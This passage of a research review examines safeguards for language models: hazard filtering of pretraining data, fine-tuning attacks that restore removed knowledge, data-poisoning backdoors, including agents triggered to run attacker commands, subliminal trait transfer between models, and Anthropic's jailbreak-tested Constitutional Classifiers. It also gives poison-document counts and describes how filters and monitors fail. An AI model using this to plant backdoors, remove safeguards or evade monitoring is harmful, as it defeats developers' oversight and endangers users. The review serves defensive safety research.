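With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from skill at eliminating implausible answers rather than knowledge of biology, but the test cannot separate the two. The team ruled out the possibility that the filtered models did worse because they were less used to exam questions. When a filtered and an unfiltered model received extra training on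 almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points, so the gap between them did not change.

The general tests cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is safer to conclude that the filter did no visible harm than that it helped. The team warns that deleting so much text may have effects that these broad tests do not detect.

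The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of biology, because the researchers stopped training it once it scored 50 per cent on the full biology test and spent the rest of their money on filtering. They therefore showed that a filter can remove a small amount of knowledge from a small model.

### Teaching the knowledge back

An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing subject. Deep Ignorance simulated this by training its models on the 24,453 hazardous papers, the kind of papers that WMDP's exam questions came from. The attack went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates.

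For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before any attack, it was about as effective as filtering, and it did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. But its protection collapsed after a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models learned more slowly, and after 10,000 updates they still scored below the unfiltered model.

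The team's second attack, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text with no biology papers, shows why. The circuit-broken models recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. The Wikipedia text had not taught the circuit-broken models this knowledge, so it must have still been in their weights.

Post-training usually leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact and adds a tendency to refuse or to break down. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that calls such a change a "wrapper". Because a single habit of refusing covers thousands of facts, fine-tuning that weakens it exposes all of them at once, including many that the attacker has never heard of. If the model never learned the facts, the attacker has to supply them, and fine-tuning on a paper about one virus teaches the model mainly about that virus.

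This also helps explain why brief fine-tuning reversed the effect of the filters that Creţu and colleagues tested on image models. Ordinary photographs of children are easy to find, and a few of them teach the model most of what it needs. Technical biology consists of many separate facts, which take longer to teach.

Ten thousand updates is still not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, roughly 0.2 per cent of the chip time used to train the model. This is far below the standard set by Creţu and colleagues, that an attack should take roughly as many resources as training a new model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review that shares two lead authors with the experiment, that such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

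The team hopes that attackers will run short of data rather than computing power. The WMDP paper reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and collecting dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. But much of that money paid experts to write and select material, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index. Nobody has measured how well an attacker could do with carelessly selected papers. In a blog post on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI claims only "resistance", not "robustness", and hopes that this is enough against people with little data.

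Those people may not be the main concern for the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning and running a frontier open-weight model takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. Some of those groups could hire a biologist to supply the knowledge that filtering removed.

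### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data does not stop a model from using such text when it appears in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models were close to guessing without the relevant abstract in the prompt, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when it was included.

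Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model whenever hazardous biology comes up, wherever the text came from. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and every combination of defences failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract.

How much this weakens the safeguard depends on what a search tool adds. The Deep Ignorance researchers argue that if dangerous text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, an ignorant model with a search engine would be less dangerous than an informed one. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this on large models. The Deep Ignorance test provides little evidence either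 way, because the abstract contained the answer and no search was needed.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the final training stage. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the false papers still taught the models the subject's vocabulary and style, which helped them guess.

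### Removing words instead of documents

Most of what the blocklist deleted was harmless, partly because it discarded whole documents. A long article on farming could be lost because of one paragraph on a plant disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted only the relevant tokens. Radford already had reason to think that small fragments of text matter, because he and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on English pages with occasional French phrases, and the model picked up some basic French.

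Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve biology. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier marked each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" means one thing in a clinic and another in computing. Training then treated the marked tokens in one of two ways:

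- **Masking.** The model still reads the medical words as context, but training does not adjust the parameters to predict them.
- **Removal.** The software also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical writing as well as the filtered model. For the largest model, removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting training computation about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens was equivalent to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. Both factors grew with model size. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to guessing, while their scores in other subjects barely changed, apart from a small loss in biology.

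Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an "unlearning" method that trains a finished model to replace its internal representation of a subject with noise.

| Safeguard, 1.8-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning needed to catch up, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times |
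| Masking medical tokens | 3 times |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 times |

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, document filtering was only slightly better than unlearning, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reported an advantage of more than ten times over post-training methods. The two experiments are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford used a different subject, smaller models and a threshold that balanced missed documents against wrongly deleted ones, while EleutherAI and its partners deleted far more than necessary. The difference suggests that the tenfold advantage is specific to one aggressive filter and does not apply to document filtering in general.

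Token filtering became much less effective with even a small rise in the classifier's error rate, which the researchers simulated by randomly flipping some of its decisions. Lowering the classifier's threshold compensated for poor labels, but it also deleted more harmless text, which made the models worse at other tasks.

Another approach keeps hazardous text in the training data. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, directs the updates from that text into a chosen group of parameters, which the developer can later delete. Rathi and Radford say its main attraction is that it should tolerate imperfect labels. If the chosen parameters already handle a subject, an unlabelled document on that subject should tend to use them too. Rathi and Radford do not test the method, however, and a developer that released the complete model would also release the hazardous parameters.

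### What companies report

Anthropic ran its own filtering experiment in 2025, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the EleutherAI team, it used classifiers to identify whole documents to remove. Rathi, who is affiliated with Anthropic, and Radford describe the filtering as effective and robust. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests as evidence that the filtering was ineffective. They suggest that the result may depend on implementation details, but they cannot say which ones because developers often don't report how much data a filter removed or how much computation it used.

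Several other developers, including Google and Meta, have mentioned filtering for harmful content, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none of them gives precise details of what it filtered, how, how much or with what effect. A safety report can describe a filter that removed 0.1 per cent of a corpus in the same words as one that removed 10 per cent. The European summaries do not provide these details either, because they cover only the removal of illegal content, and virology papers are legal.

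EleutherAI's blog post attributes companies' silence to competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits. Those are reasons to withhold any detailed account of training data, but they would not prevent a company from publishing a filter's error rates, or the scores of two small models trained with and without the filter.

Outsiders can check EleutherAI's claims because the team published its code and models, including unfiltered ones. Anyone with a few AI chips can repeat the attacks or invent stronger ones. As a precaution, the team did not release its filtered pretraining data. OpenAI deserves some credit for testing gpt-oss in a similar way. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

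### Larger models and larger corpora

The blocklist caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but if the classifier was about right that 0.94 per cent of the corpus was hazardous, the blocklist still missed nearly 80,000. That is more than three times the number of papers in the fine-tuning attack, though web pages are usually much shorter than papers. The 6.9-billion-parameter model evidently learned little from them. At the same rates, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which would be the least that OpenAI can have used for GPT-6 Astra, would still contain about 1.6 million hazardous documents after filtering, and a larger model learns more from each one.

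Rathi and Radford's results are reassuring on one point, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But that gap compares models of the same size, and a large filtered model could still know more about a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for the largest training runs with published estimates. If document filtering cut the effective computation on a hazardous subject 30-fold, a model trained at that scale would know as much about the subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about 500 times what the *Deep Ignorance* team used for its unfiltered model. With a 7,000-fold cut, it would be only about twice what the team used.

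This is a rough illustration because the factors come from medicine and from much smaller models. If they continued to grow, a frontier model would know less than these figures suggest. Rathi and Radford also consider that filtering might become less effective beyond some size, because a very capable model can work out a subject from a few examples. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They also found that undoing any of the safeguards took less fine-tuning in larger models, measured as a share of the original training computation.

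Mohri and colleagues' paper concerns quality filters, which discard repetitive or badly written pages, though its title sounds like an argument against filtering in general. The researchers took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, often for many passes. Small models did better on filtered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually became better at predicting text from three other collections. By extrapolation, training on all 240 trillion tokens of an older Common Crawl collection would overtake training on one standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest estimated runs.

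A hazard filter has a different purpose, which is to make the model bad at one subject, so a finding that models learn something from almost any text is a reason to remove text on that subject. But the study also makes over-filtering look more wasteful. If a large enough model can benefit from pages that developers now throw away, then the roughly 30 million harmless documents that the blocklist deleted had some training value, and a more precise filter is worth the extra resources.

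Mohri and colleagues added documents with all their words in random order to the training data, and models with 330 million parameters still improved. A model can learn from a shuffled page containing both "France" and "Paris" that the two are connected. Fragments of a hazardous page that survive a filter might be similarly useful to a model. If developers relax their quality filters as computing power grows, more pages will get through, and a separate hazard filter will have more to catch.

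### Dual-use subjects and closed models

Deep Ignorance had an unusually convenient target, because experts had already sorted the papers into hazardous and general biology, and most people don't need the hazardous material. Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity among the harder cases, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Engineers have to understand how someone would exploit a flaw in order to repair it, so a filter that removed those explanations would also make the model worse at repairs. The same knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming manuals and discussions, so deleting it could damage the model's general ability to write code.

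Narrow topics are also difficult to filter effectively. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filters build more durable safeguards when they remove an entire scientific or engineering field than when they remove a niche topic within one. Removing a whole field harms legitimate users more, so developers may be least willing to use the most effective filters.

Rathi and Radford suggest training two versions, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one further on the removed material, which would cost much less than a second full training run. An attacker could use the same method, but would have to find the deleted text, which the developer already has.

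This works only for closed models, where the case for filtering is weaker because the company can already check requests and answers. Filtering the training data as well makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists, and the damage is slow to repair. Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues reply in *Deep Ignorance* that checks on requests reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them. They add that continued ignorance under fine-tuning is strong evidence that a model cannot help an attacker, while refusals alone are not.

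They also see an advantage in the model's ability to use text in the prompt. A company could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This is plausible for looking up a fact. For research, it assumes that a model can use an unfamiliar subject as well as one it has studied, which Casper and colleagues say nobody has tested. If it cannot, the trusted biologists will get a worse assistant.

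The risk of theft is a better argument for filtering closed models, since a thief would still have to teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out. A filtered model may also be easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford expect that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give a classifier more text to check.

### Knowledge and behaviour

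Filtering has been much less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and Kenneth Li and colleagues trained models on data with toxic or otherwise harmful text removed. After the usual safety training, some of these models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* tested Maini and colleagues' models against fine-tuning attacks and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones.

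Both research groups concluded that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesises that this is true of behaviour but not of knowledge, which fits the results so far. A model can put an insult together from ordinary words and an understanding of what people dislike, so no practical filter could remove everything from which it might learn to be rude. The method for growing a particular virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the method.

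Rathi and Radford tested a related worry, that a model without knowledge of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests did not rise notably. They attribute this to the model only having to detect unfamiliar words. A model trained without toxic text has a harder task, because it has seen the words in training and has to distinguish between ways of using them.

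Document filtering did worse in the same test, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing branches of medicine. A developer that removed all of virology could therefore train its model to refuse virology questions, but might struggle to train it to answer questions about vaccines while refusing those about making a virus more infectious.

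Some researchers want to filter text about AI itself. One proposal is to reduce the number of stories in which AI systems deceive or attack people, in case models learn to imitate that behavior. Another is to remove technical material on how developers test and monitor their models, so that a misbehaving model would know less about avoiding detection. Rathi and Radford mention both proposals and expect their results to extend to them, but their experiments test neither.

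If the distinction between knowledge and behaviour holds, the second proposal is more likely to work, because the design of a particular test is a specific fact that a limited number of documents describe. Deception is a general idea that appears throughout novels, history and news, and a model could learn it from human characters without reading any stories about machines. Removing those stories might still make a model less likely to deceive by default, even if it remained capable of deception. That would be useful in a closed model, but a short round of fine-tuning could probably reverse it in an open-weight model.

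## Poisoned documents and transmitted traits: data that content filters pass

The Deep Ignorance filter could find papers on dangerous viruses because the subject has its own vocabulary. Other harmful training data is much harder to detect from its content. An attacker can plant documents that teach a model a hidden response to a particular phrase, and a model that writes training data for another can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects will let both through, so a developer may have to rely on knowing where the data came from.

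### A fixed number of planted documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a training set to change what a model learns. Pretraining is vulnerable because developers collect pages from the public web, where anyone can publish. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

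Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, or about 100,000 books. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard corpus had 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

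A hundred documents did not reliably install the backdoor in any model, but 250 reliably installed it in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the documents' effect. One likely reason is that the clean text did not contain the trigger, so it did little to counteract what the models learned from the planted documents. The researchers also note that larger models learn from fewer examples.

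The backdoor only made the model produce nonsense when the trigger appeared, which is a nuisance but gives an attacker no information or control. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it without post-training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety training, have proved harder to install.

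Filtering is much harder because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 250 documents would be one in 15 million, so inspecting a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A filter with 95 per cent recall would still miss 250 of 5,000 planted documents. A filter for poisoned documents fails if it misses a few hundred, whereas the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* missed tens of thousands of hazardous documents and the model still learned little from them.

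Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for a more harmful behaviour, complying with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The number also mattered more than the share in *SilentCall* (2026), though more poisoned examples were needed. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a model secretly misuse its software tools. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

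### Later tests on worse behaviour

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor that triggers a much more dangerous response. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent came from about 500,000 planted documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing.

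| Model size (parameters) | Success per attempt, 0.1% of corpus planted | At least one success in 32 attempts, 0.1% planted | At least one success in 32 attempts, 250 documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 0% |

These results are for the more effective of two triggers. With the other trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of prompts. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran it, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

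The failure with 250 documents shows that the earlier study's number does not carry over to harder behaviours. A constant number might still be enough for each behaviour, but it would be much larger. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test this at the scale of commercial models. They expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks succeeded more often on larger models in their tests.

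Other results are less consistent. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One that changed the sentiment of a model's answers succeeded in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poisoning depends on a model's size and on how far its training has progressed.

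Evidence on whether clean post-training helps is also mixed. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, it left the more effective backdoor intact. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes posts in public discussions that made models favour one thing over another, and instruction tuning removed much of that preference. Larger models recovered better in this experiment, although they were more vulnerable in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent.

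### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Developers often train a model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has generated. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

In the basic experiment, researchers give the teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer containing anything else. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers and ask it for its favourite animal. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent in the comparison group. Nature Asia's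 *LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026) reports that a teacher trained to behave harmfully also passed on this behaviour, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per student. The largest effect they describe concerned a politician. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to admire him. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell such sequences from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, which suggests that a filter has very little to detect.

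The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Training Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred dogs made it less likely to name dogs. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

Some student models acquire conditional behaviors as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that used French only when a prompt contained certain names. Its students partly learned this rule from number sequences that contained neither names nor French, though they never matched the teacher.

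### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why the teacher and student usually have to share a starting model. Suppose both begin with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small shift Δ in them. For any input, let *J* be the table of rates at which the model's outputs change with each parameter. The shift changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ.

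If the student trains to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, one small step of gradient descent moves its parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this by the teacher's shift, entry by entry, and adding up the results shows whether the two moves point the same way:

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the teacher's shift is (3, 1). An output that changes at rates (1, −2) with respect to those parameters rises by 3 − 2 = 1. To match it, the student moves in the direction (1, −2). Its second parameter moves opposite to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two moves is still positive, since 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1.

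The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different parameters, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. Even when the starting parameters match, the guarantee covers only one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, while real students take thousands of steps on sampled text. It also ensures only that the product is never negative, so the product can still be close to zero.

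Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that plain gradient descent, the method in the proof, did not transmit preferences in their language models because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam, the usual method, limits the influence of those parameters and did transmit the preferences. The researchers attribute the effect to steering vectors, lists of numbers that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. The teacher's system prompt acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Adding a vector from one model's internal state did not reliably help to predict the numbers another model generated, which is consistent with transmission requiring a shared starting model.

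### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect appeared only with LoRA and not when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw preferences pass between models only under this kind of low-rank training.

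The result also depended on the test prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested Qwen with its default system prompt, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of answers, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. When they tested the same model without the system prompt, it mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent.

These results make subliminal learning less worrying for developers who train all of a model's weights, but also make it hard to declare a model immune. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred weakly with a small set of added weights and strongly with a larger set. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested Ministral only with the small set, so a different number of added weights might have produced an effect.

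Training examples are not the only way a trait can pass between models. In reinforcement learning, a judge model often scores a student model's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's trait can pass to the student through the scores alone, though in its 48 experiments this happened in some settings but not others.

### Filters that knew what to look for

Subliminal learning usually fails between different models, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related effect that crosses model families. The researchers had a model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. Student models from other developers still acquired the liking when trained on the remaining answers. The researchers suspect that many models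 have learned similar associations between a subject and subtle choices of wording.

The researchers tested eleven data-level defences. In the main tests, the filters caught at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned examples, even when the team gave the filtering model the target and the method. Versions given less information wrongly flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean examples, so the filters hardly distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. The same filters caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset, so they can detect some kinds of poisoning.

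The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of examples at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
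| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Rewriting helped most for some targets, and the classifier worked completely for one, but a real defender would not have the poisoned examples it used. Testing the finished model was more promising. When the team asked models direct questions, a judge model flagged something odd in every test of a poisoned model and in 30 per cent of tests of the clean model. The method did much worse when the liking appeared only after a trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the weights that fine-tuning added, without the training data.

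Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. Draganov and colleagues' results weaken the part of this argument about inspecting data, since inspection failed even when the defender knew the method.

Unlike in Souly and colleagues' tests, the share of poisoned examples mattered in these experiments, so dilution helped. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A developer that limits how much of its data comes from any one model would therefore reduce the risk, but it has to know which model produced which data.

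### What a record of origin can flag

For web pages, the useful information is who could have changed the text before the crawler copied it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large open corpus. That is more than the 0.1 per cent in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. With a record of recent anonymous edits, a developer could use an older version of a page or give the new text less weight. The record would need to cover parts of pages, because a list of domains would attribute a stranger's comment on a news article to the newspaper.

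Most anonymous text is harmless, so a developer that dropped all of it would lose a lot of harmless text to remove a few hundred poisoned documents. The record may be more useful after someone discovers a backdoor. If the trigger is a rare phrase, a search like OLMoTrace's would find the documents that contain it, and the record would show what else came from the same source and which other models trained on that source.

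For synthetic data, a developer needs to know which model generated each example, what starting model that generator came from and what system prompt it had. The prompt matters because it was the source of the trait in the owl experiment. The record should also name any model that scored answers in reinforcement learning. The developer could then choose a generator from a different family than the model being trained, which should block ordinary subliminal learning but not the effect that Draganov and colleagues found. The developer could also test the generator for unwanted traits before using its data, but the generator may have a trait that nobody has thought to test for, and the record would not reveal it.

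Developers have published little about how fully they keep such records. In their European summaries, OpenAI named only some of the models that generated its synthetic data, and Anthropic named none. Common Crawl gives the address of each page it copied but does not identify who wrote each part. The companies may keep fuller records internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the summaries whether either company could trace a hidden response to the documents or model that caused it.

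## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering a model's inputs and outputs

A developer that cannot find every hazardous or poisoned document in the training data can still check what people ask the finished model and what it answers. Anthropic built its system for this, Constitutional Classifiers, mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Claude is trained to refuse such requests, but people can often get around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give an answer it would normally withhold.

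### From written rules to classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first version. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted ones. The team turned the rules into classifiers in five steps:

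1. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests covering every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another language model discarded any accidental refusals.
3. Software translated and paraphrased the examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. The team added harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.
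5. It fine-tuned language models on all of this to tell harmful text from harmless.

Anthropic changes what the filter blocks by editing the rules and generating new examples, which is quicker than collecting and labelling thousands of real conversations. The team found that the list of permitted subjects was essential for limiting over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

An input classifier reads the request. An output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and scores it after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The input classifier also looks for requests written to get an answer past the output classifier.

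The output classifier has to estimate from the first few words whether the whole answer will be harmful. If *p*ₜ is its estimate after token *t*, one way to train it uses the highest estimate so far:

score after *T* tokens = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_T)

Suppose the estimates for the first four tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The scores are then 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60, and with a threshold of 0.5 the answer stops at the third token. The score never falls, because the system cannot undo a stop in deployment.

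This heavily penalizes false alarms during training. For a harmless answer, the penalty at each token is −log(1 − score). If a harmless answer of 100 tokens has a single spike of 0.60 at the third token, the score stays at 0.60 or above for the remaining 98 positions, and the penalties add up to about 90. If each token counted separately, the spike would add only 0.92. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only when there is good evidence that the answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that training the classifier this way improved its performance.

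### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They had a list of ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell whether an answer is wrong. This focus makes sense for novices, but an expert who lacks one fact may need only one answer.

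The team estimated from usage logs that participants had spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No attack got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The best attempt got it to answer six with a similar level of detail. One apparent success was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

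The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports a test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of computing. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with them, a difference of about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000 that could have been chance. At a billion requests, a real increase of that size would mean 3.8 million extra refusals.

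Anthropic generated the test prompts itself and kept them out of the classifiers' training data, but human attackers may use methods that its software did not produce. In February 2025 it therefore invited the public to spend a week trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline.

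Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, although in practice it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filter. But a real attacker would have more than a week. The two human tests took roughly similar amounts of time but had different results, partly because the prototype blocked more, so hours of testing are only a rough guide to how hard a filter is to break.

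### A cheaper first check

In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic names extra computation and refusals as the first version's drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which combines a two-stage check, classifiers that judge a request and its answer together, and probes. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while handling a request. It needs little extra computation because the model produces those numbers anyway.

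In a two-stage check, a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. If the second classifier would add 23.7 per cent to computation by reading all the traffic, reading only 5 per cent of it would add about 1.2 per cent. The *Deep Ignorance* filter saved computation in the same way and had the same drawback, because anything the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

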